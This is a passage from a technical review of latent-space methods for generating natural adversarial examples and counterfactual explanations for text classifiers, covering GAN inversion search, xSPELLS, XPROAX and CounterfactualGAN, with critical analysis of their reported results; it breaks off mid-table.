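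The autoencoders of Pathak and colleagues reproduce text most faithfully. Their version based on Qwen2.5 reproduced 97.4 per cent of news documents of up to 1,024 tokens word for word, compared with 13.4 per cent for an earlier autoencoder 15 times its size. The Qwen2.5 version represents each document by 256 vectors of 896 numbers, whereas Optimus uses 32 numbers. In the Gemma version, pressure towards a Gaussian brought the extreme coordinates under control but reduced exact reproduction from 53.6 to 29.8 per cent. Adding a network layer on each side of the latent space raised it to 70.6 per cent. Pathak and colleagues describe the balance between fidelity, compression and smoothness as a fundamental constraint. They caution that generating text in such a dense space may require strong external guidance, like the image features that steered the diffusion model in their captioning experiment.

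## Searching a generator's latent space: natural adversarial examples

A latent-space method needs a rule for where to move the vector. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple one: of the vectors whose decoded output gets a different label, take the one closest to the original. Their method was an early one of this kind to cover both text and images. They were looking for adversarial examples, but the same search can produce counterfactual explanations. Their text generator is long out of date, although the rule works with any generator.

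"Generating Natural Adversarial Examples" criticizes existing attacks for producing inputs a classifier would hardly ever meet in use, such as images covered in noise or ungrammatical sentences. It instead searches only among the outputs of a network trained to imitate real data.

### Generative adversarial networks and the inverter

That network was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a random vector z into an artificial example, such as an image of a digit. The critic C receives real and artificial examples and learns to give the real ones higher scores. The generator learns to raise the scores of its own output. Both work on the same quantity, which the critic tries to increase and the generator to decrease:

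E[ C(x) ] − E[ C(G(z)) ]

The first average is over real examples x and the second is over random vectors z, usually drawn from a standard Gaussian. If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish real examples from generated ones, and the generator turns any random vector into a realistic example.

A GAN has no encoder, so it offers no way to find the vector for a given input. Zhao, Dua and Singh added a network for this, the inverter I, and trained it to minimise

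E[ ‖G(I(x)) − x‖ ] + λ · E[ L(z, I(G(z))) ]

The first term measures how far a real example is from the version that the generator rebuilds from its inverted vector. The second term uses a divergence L to measure how well the inverter recovers the random vectors behind generated examples. This keeps the inverted vectors in the Gaussian region that the generator was trained on.

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the generator is fully trained before the inverter's training begins. An autoencoder's decoder learns to reproduce particular inputs, but this generator only learns to produce realistic output. If the generator cannot produce a given sentence, no inverter can find a vector for it.

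### The nearest vector that changes the label

The method returns x* = G(z*), where

z* = the z that minimises ‖z − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

Because the condition applies to the decoded output, every result has a changed label, but the change in wording may not be small. If the rebuilt example G(I(x)) already gets a different label from x, the nearest vector is I(x) itself. The distance is then zero, and every difference between x and x* is reconstruction error.

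Zhao, Dua and Singh treated the classifier as a black box, so they had no gradient to follow and sampled at random. Their basic search adds random noise to I(x), starting with noise vectors of length 0 to 0.01. For text, it decodes 100 of these noisy versions of I(x) and classifies the resulting sentences. If no label changes, it moves to the next ring, from 0.01 to 0.02, and so on. Once any labels change, it returns the example with a changed label whose vector is closest to I(x). Reaching a distance of 0.26 takes 26 rings, or 2,600 decoded and classified sentences.

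A faster version begins with a wide radius and shrinks it. Whenever a sample changes the label, the distance of the closest such sample becomes the new radius. When none does, the search drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrow, it checks thin rings just inside the best distance found, and stops after a set number of failures in a row. This version was about four times as fast and gave similar results.

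Neither version of the search is sure to find the nearest vector with a different label. The distance to the vector it finds is an upper limit on the true minimum, and in the 100-dimensional space used for text, that limit may be well above the minimum. Among 100 random directions, the one closest to any particular direction is typically still about 75 degrees away, so the search can easily miss a closer vector that changes the label.

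### Generating text

A GAN cannot be applied directly to sentences, because the critic's gradient cannot pass through the generator's choice of words. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by running the GAN on continuous vectors, called codes. Its model, ARAE, uses an autoencoder to turn each sentence into a code and back. The generator produces artificial codes from random noise, and the critic compares them with the codes of real sentences.

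Zhao, Dua and Singh attached their inverter to this model. The encoder turns a sentence into a code of 300 numbers, and the inverter turns that code into a vector of 100 numbers. The search takes place in the space of these vectors. The generator turns each candidate vector into a new code, and the decoder turns that code into a sentence. Each step can introduce errors. The researchers trained the model on sentences of up to ten words from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a collection of 570,000 pairs of short English sentences.

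### Results on textual entailment

Each SNLI pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The method changed only the hypothesis. Zhao, Dua and Singh tested the method on three classifiers: one that averages word vectors, one built on an LSTM, and a TreeLSTM, which also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

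In one example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling" and the hypothesis is "The man is walking his dog", a contradiction. The simplest classifier switched to entailment when the hypothesis became "The man is walking by the dog". The LSTM switched to entailment for "The person is walking a dog", and the TreeLSTM switched to neutral for "A man is winning a race".

The first two results are informative because a small rewording exposed an obvious mistake. The third is fluent, but so little of the original remains that a reader cannot tell what the TreeLSTM relied on.

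Zhao, Dua and Singh asked people whether the new hypotheses were grammatical and similar to the originals. They used 20 sentence pairs and got four responses to each question. They also measured the average latent distance to the new hypothesis over 1,260 test sentences.

| Classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Average latent distance | Grammatical, according to raters (%) | Similar to the original, according to raters (%) |
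|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Word-vector average | 62.0 | 0.12 | not rated | not rated |
| LSTM | 69.6 | 0.14 | 86 | 81 |
| TreeLSTM | 89.0 | 0.26 | 78 | 58 |

If all four people judged every sentence, each percentage is based on 80 answers. The difference in grammar could then be due to chance, but the difference in similarity probably is not. Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, ran another small study of 20 outputs that the method produced against the TreeLSTM and got nearly the same figures. Their raters found 79.6 per cent semantically sound and 56.3 per cent similar to the original.

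Zhao, Dua and Singh saw the growing distance as a benefit because it lets a user compare the robustness of classifiers without labelled data. It is a drawback for explanation, however, because counterfactuals resemble the original less as the classifier improves.

The distances are also small given how much of the text changes. If the inverted vectors follow a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, their typical length is 10, so the average move is 1 to 3 per cent of that. Moves this short are unlikely to leave the region that training covered. The text more likely changes so much because neighbouring vectors decode to unrelated sentences, as Shen and colleagues found in other autoencoders.

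### Results on machine translation

The second text experiment used the October 2017 version of Google Translate, from English to German. A translation has no class label, so Zhao, Dua and Singh replaced the label test with a check for some property of the German output. One check was whether the output contained the word "stehen" ("stand"). Starting from "A man and woman sitting on the sidewalk", the search found "A man and woman stand on the bench", which Google translated correctly. The search condition can therefore be almost anything a program can test.

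Zhao, Dua and Singh also searched for English sentences with two verbs whose translations had lost one. Starting from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating", the search found "People sitting in a living room eating", and the German translation lost "eating". They concluded that Google often dropped such "-ing" verbs. But they gave only a handful of examples and no count, and some of the English was odd, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", which also lost a verb in translation. It is therefore unclear whether the translator has a general weakness or was confused by unnatural English.

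### Does the generator keep the text natural?

A generator trained on real sentences is supposed to keep the search among realistic ones. This assumes that the generator has learned the distribution of real text around every input, not just on average. Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledged that the quality of the examples depends on the GAN, and that researchers doubted whether GANs learn the true distribution. They had to balance the sizes of the generator, critic and inverter carefully to keep training from failing.

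The assumption held better for images. When people compared changed digits, they found the method's changes more natural than those of a standard gradient attack 78 per cent of the time. The text experiments had no such comparison.

ARAE's samples were far from real text. After training on SNLI, it produced sentences such as "The man got stolen with young dinner bag". A language model trained on real sentences gave ARAE's samples a perplexity of 44.3, compared with 87.8 for samples from an ordinary autoencoder and 18.8 for those from a plain language model.

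Human raters judged ARAE more harshly. In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka and colleagues (2018) trained several models on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries and had people rate the fluency of random samples from 1 to 5. Real sentences scored 4.42, a VAE 3.46 and a plain language model 2.69. ARAE scored 2.08 with its default settings and 1.68 with settings matched to the other models. Cífka and colleagues suggested that the news data may have been harder than ARAE's original test data, or that the model was sensitive to its settings.

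The matched version of ARAE did much better when it reconstructed real sentences, scoring 3.56 for fluency and 3.35 for preserving the meaning. The VAE's reconstructions were more fluent, at 3.87, but scored only 1.39 for meaning. Zhao, Dua and Singh's search starts from a real sentence, but every candidate passes through the generator, so the candidates' quality is probably between that of ARAE's samples and its reconstructions.

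When Zhao, Kim and colleagues scrambled sentences before encoding them, ARAE tended to return natural sentences. It turned "A woman sunglasses wearing" back into "A woman wearing sunglasses". But it turned "Pets down the galloping street", a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", into "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". A generator that maps every vector to something close to a familiar sentence can make a counterfactual more readable by adding content that was not in the input.

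Fluent output may still be implausible. For a premise about a man walking among large trees, the search changed "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". Random changes to a sentence about a guitarist on stage included "A man is playing with an elephant". Both new sentences are grammatical, and the question the raters answered would not have identified them as implausible.

One remedy is to check the finished text. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) replaced words directly and accepted a change only if the sentence's average word vector stayed close to the original's and a language model gave both versions similar probabilities. The latent search uses neither test and relies on the generator for fluency and on latent distance for similarity.

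ARAE was a reasonable choice for its time. *Collaborative Training of GANs in Continuous and Discrete Spaces for Text Generation* (2020) reports that an ARAE-like model did better than most GANs that generate words directly. Zhao, Dua and Singh expected to replace ARAE with a VAE or a better GAN as these improved.

### Training a network to produce the text in one pass

Ren, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models*, removed the search by training a VAE to write texts that a particular sentiment classifier gets wrong. The decoder receives the latent vector and a vector for the sentiment that a human reader should see, such as "negative". They trained the model to reconstruct the input, make the classifier choose the opposite label, and fool a separate discriminator for each class, which compares the output with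 real reviews.

In this design, the classifier's gradient has to reach the decoder, but it can't pass through a choice of individual words. During training, Ren and colleagues therefore gave the classifier a weighted mixture of all the word vectors in the vocabulary, with most of the weight on the most likely words. The gradient can pass through these weights because they can change gradually. This method requires full access to the classifier, and the generator has to be retrained for each new classifier. Zhao, Dua and Singh's search can reuse the same generator and needs only the classifier's answers, but it has to query the classifier for every candidate.

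Training took about one hour on roughly 8,500 short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and about three hours on 20,000 longer ones from IMDB. Rewriting a review then took 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger, a word-editing attack. The rewritten text changed the classifier's label in 87.1 per cent of cases on Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8 per cent on IMDB, slightly more often than TextBugger's did.

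The rewritten reviews were less convincing than one would expect from these figures. In one, "read the novel" became "love the book", which Ren and colleagues described as still fluent, but the full phrase was now "love the book some years ago", and the reviewer later claimed to have "read this movie". The classifier's prediction changed from 98 per cent negative to 94 per cent positive, although the review still ended by saying that the film "sucks". With so many scattered changes, nobody could tell which one had misled the classifier.

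The VAE can also write reviews from random vectors. These have no original, so they cannot explain a particular decision, but they show what each part of the training contributes. On Rotten Tomatoes, reviews from an ordinary VAE fooled the classifier 10.3 per cent of the time, and those from the full model did so 90.2 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues then read 100 generated reviews and defined "validity" as the share to which a person would assign the intended sentiment but the classifier would not. Validity was 75 per cent with the discriminators. Without them it was 15 per cent, because the model learned to fool the classifier by inserting words such as "bad" into positive reviews, which changed the sentiment for people too.

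Ren and colleagues report perplexity scores of 2.79 with the discriminators and 7.32 without. These look low because their formula leaves out the final exponential. If the logarithms are natural, the usual definition gives about 16 and 1,500. The discriminators therefore improved fluency a great deal, but the language model used for scoring was trained on the same reviews as the generator, so it would tend to give low perplexity to stock phrases from those reviews. Perplexity also rose as more weight was given to fooling the classifier.

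## xSPELLS: sampling sentences around an input with a variational autoencoder

xSPELLS, a method for explaining classifiers of short texts, returns two groups of sentences. The five exemplars get the same label as the original sentence, and the five counter-exemplars, which are the method's counterfactual explanations, get a different one. Both groups are supposed to be close to the original in meaning, so that a reader can compare them and work out what the classifier responds to. A single counter-exemplar would show only one place where the classifier changes its answer.

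Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020) introduced xSPELLS in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*. In *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022) extended it to more kinds of text and added a second autoencoder.

### The algorithm

xSPELLS needs only the classifier's labels, so it works with any text classifier. It uses a VAE in the following steps:

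1. Encode the text x as a vector z.
2. Draw 600 random points in the latent space and keep the 200 nearest to z in straight-line distance.
3. Decode these 200 points into sentences and classify each sentence.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the classifier's label from the latent vector.
5. Choose five exemplars and five counter-exemplars from the 200 sentences.
6. List the five most frequent words in each group.

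A decision tree classifies a vector through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether its 17th number is below 0.3. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a label. The exemplars must share the original's label and fall in the same leaf as z, while the counter-exemplars must have a different label and fall outside that leaf. If one label is rare among the 200 sentences, the program adds artificial points between that label's existing points before training the tree, so that the tree has enough examples of both labels.

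The 2020 version returns the candidates nearest to z. These may be almost identical to each other, so the 2022 version chooses a set S of counter-exemplars that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

(number of candidates that S covers) − λ · Σ dist(a, z)

The sum is over the sentences a in S. Each chosen sentence covers the five candidates nearest to it, including itself. Two near-copies cover almost the same five candidates, so choosing both gains little. A greedy algorithm builds the set one sentence at a time.

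The weight λ is 1/(2d₀), where d₀ is the distance from z to the nearest candidate. Choosing that candidate therefore lowers the score by ½, and choosing one twice as far away lowers it by 1, while the coverage term can raise it by as much as 5 for either. The formula thus gives variety much more weight than closeness, which suits a survey of the classifier's behaviour around a text but works against finding the smallest change that flips the label.

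### How near the neighbours are

The search for natural adversarial examples in the previous section started with small steps in the latent space and then made them larger. Lampridis and colleagues instead sample at random, assuming that the encoder spreads texts evenly over the latent space. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random sampling may produce no close neighbours of the input.

The xSPELLS VAE has 500 latent dimensions. If encoded texts and the 600 sampled points both follow a standard Gaussian, the typical distance between z, the encoding of the original text, and a random point is √1000, or about 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. The nearest of the 600 points would be about 29 away and the 200th nearest about 31.2. Keeping the nearest third would therefore change little, and most of the "neighbours" would be about as far from the original as one unrelated text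 is from another.

In *XPROAX*, Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021) make the same objection in general terms, arguing that random sampling cannot explore a high-dimensional latent space efficiently. They designed a different search, described below.

### Tests on five collections of short texts

In 2022, Lampridis and colleagues tested xSPELLS on tweets (hate speech or neutral), sentences from film reviews (positive or negative), YouTube comments (spam or not), political statements (true or false) and questions (about an entity or about something else). Each collection contained between 1,778 and 12,788 texts, with average lengths ranging from 9 to 22 words.

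They explained two classifiers for each collection: a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and a neural network with an LSTM layer. Some were weak, with accuracy of about 60 per cent on the political statements and 67 to 73 per cent on the film reviews, compared with 84 to 92 per cent on the rest.

In the main result, the latent decision tree agreed with the classifier on an average of 97 to 99 per cent of the 200 sentences, a share that Lampridis and colleagues call fidelity. They compared this with LIME, a widely used method that deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses to give each word a weight. LIME's fidelity was between 21 and 71 per cent.

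This result is weaker than it looks because fidelity is measured on the same sentences the tree was fitted to. Lampridis and colleagues used the default settings of a standard programming library, under which a tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single label. Such a tree can reproduce any labelling of 200 distinct points, including a random one. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues later ran xSPELLS on two classifiers and two collections of reviews, and its fidelity was 100 per cent in all four cases (*Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, 2024).

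LIME's scores are also hard to interpret. On the film reviews, Lampridis and colleagues reported 89 and 91 per cent for LIME in 2020, but 40 and 21 per cent in 2022. Random guessing between two labels would give about 50 per cent, so the later figures probably measure something other than agreement on labels.

### What the decision tree contributes

xSPELLS does not show the tree to the reader, because nobody knows what a condition on the 17th latent number means in words. Lampridis and colleagues leave the translation of such conditions into rules about text to future work. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi argue that fitting a model to latent features makes sense only after enough study of what those features represent. They fit theirs to words instead.

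The tree helps to select the sentences, but it has almost no effect on which counter-exemplars are chosen. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on counterfactuals for regression, describe xSPELLS as searching the latent space with the tree's help. If the leaf containing z holds only sentences with the original's label, every sentence with a different label is outside it. At a fidelity of 97 to 99 per cent, at most a handful of the 200 sentences are exceptions. Random sampling, distance and the preference for variety therefore determine nearly all of the choice.

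### A program in place of readers

The exemplars and counter-exemplars are meant to help a person understand a decision, but Lampridis and colleagues tested them with a nearest-neighbour program as a stand-in for people. Given some exemplars and counter-exemplars, the program found the one whose words were most like those of the original text and predicted that the classifier would give the original the same label. They compared its accuracy with the accuracy it reached when given random training texts from each class.

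The sentences from xSPELLS gave better predictions, especially when the program received only one or two from each group. This suggests that the exemplars resemble the original more than the counter-exemplars do. But the program compares only which words occur and how rare they are, so scrambling the words would not change its predictions, and it cannot detect that a sentence makes no sense. If the original shares no word with any of the sentences, all of them are equally distant, and the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties.

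Lampridis and colleagues also checked whether explanations change in proportion to the texts. They measured how much a text's list of frequent words differed from its nearest neighbour's and from its tenth-nearest neighbour's, then compared the two differences, allowing for the distances between the texts. On their index, where 1 is ideal, xSPELLS averaged 1.09 to 1.33 and LIME 1.05 to 1.17. They accept this slightly lower stability in exchange for more varied sentences. In both papers they call for a study with human readers, which they describe in 2022 as "definitively required".

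### Reconstruction error

Lampridis and colleagues also measured reconstruction error, by encoding and decoding texts without moving the vector.

They represented each text as a list of word weights, with higher weights for words that are rare in the collection, and measured the cosine distance between the original and the reconstruction. The distance is 0 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 if they share no words. If all words had equal weight, two 20-word sentences that shared one word would be 0.95 apart.

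xSPELLS was tried with three autoencoders. The "standard" VAE was trained on texts from the same collection as the texts to be explained, but not on those texts themselves. The "best-case" VAE had the same design but was also trained on the texts to be explained. The third was the pretrained Optimus model, fine-tuned on each collection. The table gives the average reconstruction error for the two autoencoders used in the main experiments.

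| Collection | Best-case VAE | Optimus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tweets | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Film reviews | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| YouTube comments | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Political statements | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Questions | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The standard VAE was tried on two datasets, tweets and film reviews, and had an error of about 0.95 on both. Its KL term was also vanishing, a sign of posterior collapse. KL annealing did not help enough, and the model was dropped. It had very little training data, with about 1,000 tweets or 2,000 film reviews.

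The best-case VAE shows how well the method can work when the autoencoder has been trained on the texts being explained. Lampridis and colleagues consider this realistic for developers debugging a classifier on a fixed set of examples. They also have in mind a person who asks why a website removed their comment as hate speech, but the best-case VAE does not cover this use because the comment would be new to the autoencoder. Even on its training texts, the best-case VAE lost a large part of the wording of film reviews and political statements.

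The figures also cast doubt on the earlier paper. In 2020, Lampridis and colleagues reported errors of 0.26 on tweets and 0.59 on film reviews for a VAE they described as trained on separate texts. These errors almost match those of the 2022 best-case VAE and are far from the 0.95 of the model that was in fact trained on separate texts. The match suggests, but does not prove, that the 2020 model was trained on the texts used to test it. Lampridis and colleagues state on the code page *X-SPELLS-V2* that the later version "extends and replaces" the first.

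### Which differences matter to the classifier

The change from the original to a counter-exemplar has two parts, which can be written as

x → D(z) → D(z′)

The first arrow is reconstruction error, and the second is the effect of moving to another point in the latent space. The reader sees only x and D(z′). If D(z) differs from x, the reader cannot tell which differences changed the label and which the decoder introduced for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

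An example from the 2022 paper is the negative film review "You can practically hear george orwell turning over". For the neural network, the best-case VAE produced the counter-exemplar "what empire lacks in depth it makes up for with characters". This sentence is fluent and could well occur in a film review, but it shares no words with the original. It shows that the classifier gives another label to a review that praises a film's characters, but not what in the remark about Orwell led to the negative label.

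Comparing the counter-exemplar with D(z) instead of x would remove the reconstruction error. But the explanation would then be about D(z), a sentence that nobody wrote and that may have a different label from x. The label may have changed in this way in the experiments. Lampridis and colleagues report that the random forest misclassified the Orwell review in the run with the best-case VAE but not with Optimus, while the neural network misclassified it with Optimus but not with the best-case VAE.

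A classifier's label for a fixed text cannot depend on the autoencoder used to explain it, so either the classifiers changed between runs or the reported labels belong to the reconstructed sentences. The second possibility fits the algorithm, which sorts the 200 sentences by whether they get the same label as D(z) and assumes that x has that label too.

Reconstruction error also makes it hard to diagnose a classifier. In the two cases of misclassification, the exemplars and counter-exemplars did not contrast clearly. Lampridis and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have overfitted, learning accidental details of its training data. An autoencoder that decodes nearby points into unrelated sentences would produce the same lack of contrast, and a reader cannot tell from the output which cause is responsible. *Does It Make Sense to Explain a Black Box With Another* (2024) raises a wider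 version of this objection, likening the use of opaque latent methods to explaining one black box with another.

A defender of xSPELLS could answer that it was never meant to produce minimal edits. Its reader compares two groups of sentences, and words that recur in only one group may reveal a pattern despite the noise in each sentence. This is a reasonable way to learn what a classifier tends to do with a kind of text, but it is less informative about a particular decision because the recurring words may not appear in the text being classified.

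### Different words, same meaning?

Lampridis and colleagues acknowledge that Optimus has a high reconstruction error but argue that its texts are "similar in meaning but more diverse in words". A cosine distance between word weights would indeed penalise a perfect paraphrase. Their examples test this argument only indirectly, because they printed neighbouring sentences rather than reconstructions. Even so, sentences from nearby points should be close to the original in meaning.

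The reply works best for the YouTube comment "Check out this video on youtube". Optimus produced the exemplar "yeah check out this playlist on youtube", which has nearly the same meaning. Spam comments are highly formulaic, and Optimus also had its lowest error on this collection. But one of the counter-exemplars for the same classifier was "the rules section shuffle 5 song videos", which has little to do with the original and makes little sense.

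The reply fails on questions. For "What is money made of", Optimus produced the exemplars "how many acres of space does a tennis ball occupy" and "where does american postage go to college". Both are grammatical, but they are implausible and nothing like the original in meaning.

The Orwell review gave similar results. For the neural network, the exemplars from Optimus included "a charmer from belgium" and "dark satire disguised as history". The second fits a remark about Orwell, but the first mentions charm and Belgium, which the review does not.

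Lampridis and colleagues make a similar claim about the VAE in their 2020 paper. One film review in the paper describes a debut as "eccentric enough to stave off doldrums" but "eminently forgettable". The exemplars for the random forest included "It has ever under trash without to a familiar" and "This extremely unfunny movie in at 80min". Lampridis and colleagues read "trash", "imperfect" and "extremely unfunny" as negative synonyms of "eccentric", "forgettable" and "doldrums".

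These words share a negative tone but not a meaning, and "eccentric" is closer to praise in the original. The exemplars also lose the review's combination of faint praise and dismissal. Their shared tone doesn't show that the autoencoder preserved anything, because xSPELLS selects exemplars with the same label as the original, and any collection of negative reviews would share that tone.

For the same review, LIME gave by far the most weight to the word "off". Lampridis and colleagues criticize LIME for this, since "off" says little about the reviewer's opinion. But the random forest misclassified about a third of the film reviews, and it may have relied on uninformative words. If it did rely on "off", LIME's explanation was more faithful to the classifier than the negative adjectives from xSPELLS, which hid this flaw.

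Replacing words directly kept more of the original. Lampridis and colleagues also ran Anchors, which looks for words that keep the label the same while it replaces the others. For the YouTube comment, it produced "check out movie trailers on youtube", but also "file out play list on youtube". A sentence that stays close to the original can still make no sense, but a reader can at least see which words changed.

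### Separating the autoencoder from the search

In 2020, Lampridis and colleagues wrote that xSPELLS's performance depends strictly on the autoencoder and that a better one would give more realistic sentences. In later experiments, Cai and others varied the autoencoder and the search separately, which makes it possible to test this claim. They promote competing methods in their papers, but they also print the outputs.

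Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi first ran xSPELLS on Yelp restaurant reviews and the titles of Amazon product reviews. For the title "excellent sta for beginning french students", the counter-exemplars included "lousy range only" and "no substance vhs player". For a Yelp review that said the fries were not worth coming back for, the counter-exemplars included "every i may" and "both to die". Cai and colleagues attribute these incoherent phrases to the random sampling, and add that VAEs reconstruct text poorly because of the KL term.

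They also used each method's important words to edit the original text, deleting words that supported the label and inserting words that opposed it. Edits based on a good explanation should make the classifier much less confident in its original label. Edits based on xSPELLS lowered its confidence by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 to 0.56 for LIME. A baseline that deleted random words and inserted a strong word of the opposite sentiment lowered it by 0.14 to 0.29.

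xSPELLS therefore did worse than the baseline in all four settings. This test is somewhat unfair to it, because it lists how often words occur in its sentences and does not claim to measure their importance. The result does show that its word lists are a poor guide to what the classifier relies on in a given text.

XPROAX, a method by Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi, instead starts its search from real texts that lie close to the original in the latent space but that the classifier labels differently. It moves between pairs of these texts to find new counterfactuals, then from those towards the original. The counterfactual closest to the original on each path becomes a starting point for the next round. The decoder comes from the denoising autoencoder of Shen and colleagues, which places sentences with similar wording close together.

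In their 2024 paper, Cai and colleagues gave xSPELLS the same denoising autoencoder as XPROAX, which improved its output. For the Yelp review "the desserts were very bland", its exemplars included the original sentence and "the hashbrowns were bland", and one counter-exemplar was "the mashed potato was good". But other counter-exemplars included "great hotel at this" and "they had the certain menu". XPROAX found "the desserts were very good", which changes one word and isolates the reason for the label. Both methods used the same autoencoder and classifier, so the difference in their results comes from the search.

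They then replaced the denoising autoencoder in XPROAX with a VAE of identical structure and kept the search unchanged. On Amazon titles, the average drop in confidence after editing fell from 0.57 to 0.33. For a title warning readers to stay away from a book, the denoising version had produced the counterfactual "enjoy the movie away from this book", while the VAE version produced "why is so many of these songs?" and "where s the new wave", which are unrelated to the original. A larger latent space improved the results with the denoising autoencoder but not with the VAE, so limited capacity alone does not explain the problem. Cai and colleagues suspect that the VAE failed to place similar texts close together.

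## CounterfactualGAN: training a network to produce realistic edits

xSPELLS and XPROAX search the latent space again for every text they explain. CounterfactualGAN, which Robeer and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead trains a network to find the new point in one pass. The network receives the embedding of a text (here, one vector for each token) and a target label, and returns a changed embedding for the decoder to turn into words. As in any generative adversarial network, a second network learns at the same time to tell the generated embeddings from real ones.

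### Realism as a training goal

Robeer and colleagues express their standard of realism, that nobody could tell a text from others in its domain, as a number. A discriminator g, a network that learns from the domain's texts, scores any text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to have come from the same source. A realistic counterfactual for the target y′ is then a text x′ that makes g(x′) as large as possible while satisfying

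d(f(x′), y′) ≤ ε

Here d is the distance between the classifier's output and the target, and ε is the tolerance, which extends the definition to programs that output a number, such as a severity score, instead of a label.

A discriminator removes the need for two restrictions that earlier methods used to keep counterfactuals plausible. Some methods had users rule out impossible changes, such as lowering a defendant's age, and others returned only examples from the training set.

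However, the definition does not include a distance between x and x′. A program that returned the same real negative review for every positive one would satisfy the definition. Any resemblance between the output and the original therefore has to come from how the network learns.

### Two phases of training

The encoder is a small version of BERT with 29 million parameters. It gives each token a vector of 512 numbers that depends on both the token and those around it. The decoder is a single linear layer that converts each vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

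In the first phase, the encoder and decoder learn to reproduce texts from the domain. The discriminator trains alongside them and computes two outputs from the embedding. D_adv estimates whether the embedding belongs to a real text, and D_tgt predicts the label the classifier f would give. D_tgt learns from f's predictions instead of the correct labels, so it should also learn f's mistakes.

Because D_tgt imitates the classifier, CounterfactualGAN can use D_tgt's gradient and only has to query the classifier itself, unlike Ren and colleagues' VAE, which needed full access. It still needs retraining for each new classifier, because D_tgt imitates only one.

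In the second phase, the encoder and decoder stay fixed while a generator G learns to change embeddings. After training, it produces a counterfactual as

x′ = Dec(G(Enc(x), y′))

The generator's training loss has three parts:

L = L_adv + λ_tgt · L_tgt + λ_rec · L_rec

The adversarial loss, L_adv, pushes G towards embeddings that D_adv classifies as real. The target loss, L_tgt, is large when D_tgt gives the target label y′ a low probability. For the reconstruction loss, L_rec, the generator changes the original embedding z into z′ = G(z, y′), then computes z″ = G(z′, y) to reverse the change, where y is the original label. L_rec measures how far z″ is from z and how much the words decoded from z″ differ from the original words.

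This technique, cycle reconstruction, comes from CycleGAN, a system that can turn daytime photographs into night scenes without paired examples. Suppose that G turned both "the soup was cold" and "the waiter was rude" into "everything was great". It could not recover both originals when converting back, so the loss would be high. Turning "the soup was cold" into "the soup was delicious" and back again would give a low loss. The loss therefore penalises G for returning the same memorised review for every input.

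A low reconstruction loss does not guarantee a small edit. A generator that always replaced "soup" with "waiter" when editing the text, and reversed this when reconstructing the original, would also have a low loss. The reconstruction also starts from the embedding z′ rather than the decoded words. With 512 numbers for each token, z′ could retain traces of a word that no longer appears in the text.

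### From a realistic embedding to a realistic sentence

Robeer and colleagues define realism for texts, but their discriminator takes embeddings as input. In the second phase, the loss uses the decoder's output only at the end of the round trip, so no part of it depends on the words of x′. An embedding that D_adv classifies as realistic may still decode into a bad sentence.

The decoder makes this more likely because it chooses the token at each position separately. It samples from the most probable tokens, which together hold 90 per cent of the probability. Suppose an embedding is equally compatible with "very good" and "not bad". If both positions are evenly split, the decoder will produce "very bad" or "not good" half the time. The word-by-word decoders in sentence VAEs have other faults, but they take the preceding words into account.

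The method samples five candidate texts, runs the real classifier on each and returns the one whose output is closest to the target. It does not use D_adv to make this choice. For the positive review "the movie has lots of dancing and fabulous music", the outputs in the paper include "the movie has loads of dancing and terrible music". Apart from the needless switch to "loads", this is an excellent counterfactual. Another output is "the movie has a loss of music and terrible music". If the classifier scored this one as more negative, the method would rank it above the first.

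### Tests on tweets, film reviews and sentence pairs

Robeer and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: scoring the severity of hate speech in tweets, labelling film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2) as positive or negative, and recognising textual entailment on SNLI. For each task they explained a simple white-box model, whose workings can be inspected, and two neural models, InferSent and BERT.

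CounterfactualGAN was compared with four methods that edit words directly. SEDC deletes words. PWWS+ replaces them with synonyms or antonyms from a dictionary, and Masked-LM replaces up to five random words with a language model's suggestions. TextFooler, an adversarial attack, substitutes synonyms and tries to preserve the meaning, so it is at a disadvantage when the aim is a visible change.

The table shows how well the outputs matched their targets. For tweets, this is the mean squared error between the model's score and the target score, so lower is better. For the other tasks, it is F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and is 1 when every text gets its target label. The last two columns give the average change in meaning, measured by a separate sentence encoder on a scale from 0 to 1.

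| Task | Model explained | Target match, CounterfactualGAN | Target match, best baseline | Change in meaning, CounterfactualGAN | Change in meaning, largest baseline |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tweets (error) | White-box | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Tweets (error) | InferSent | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
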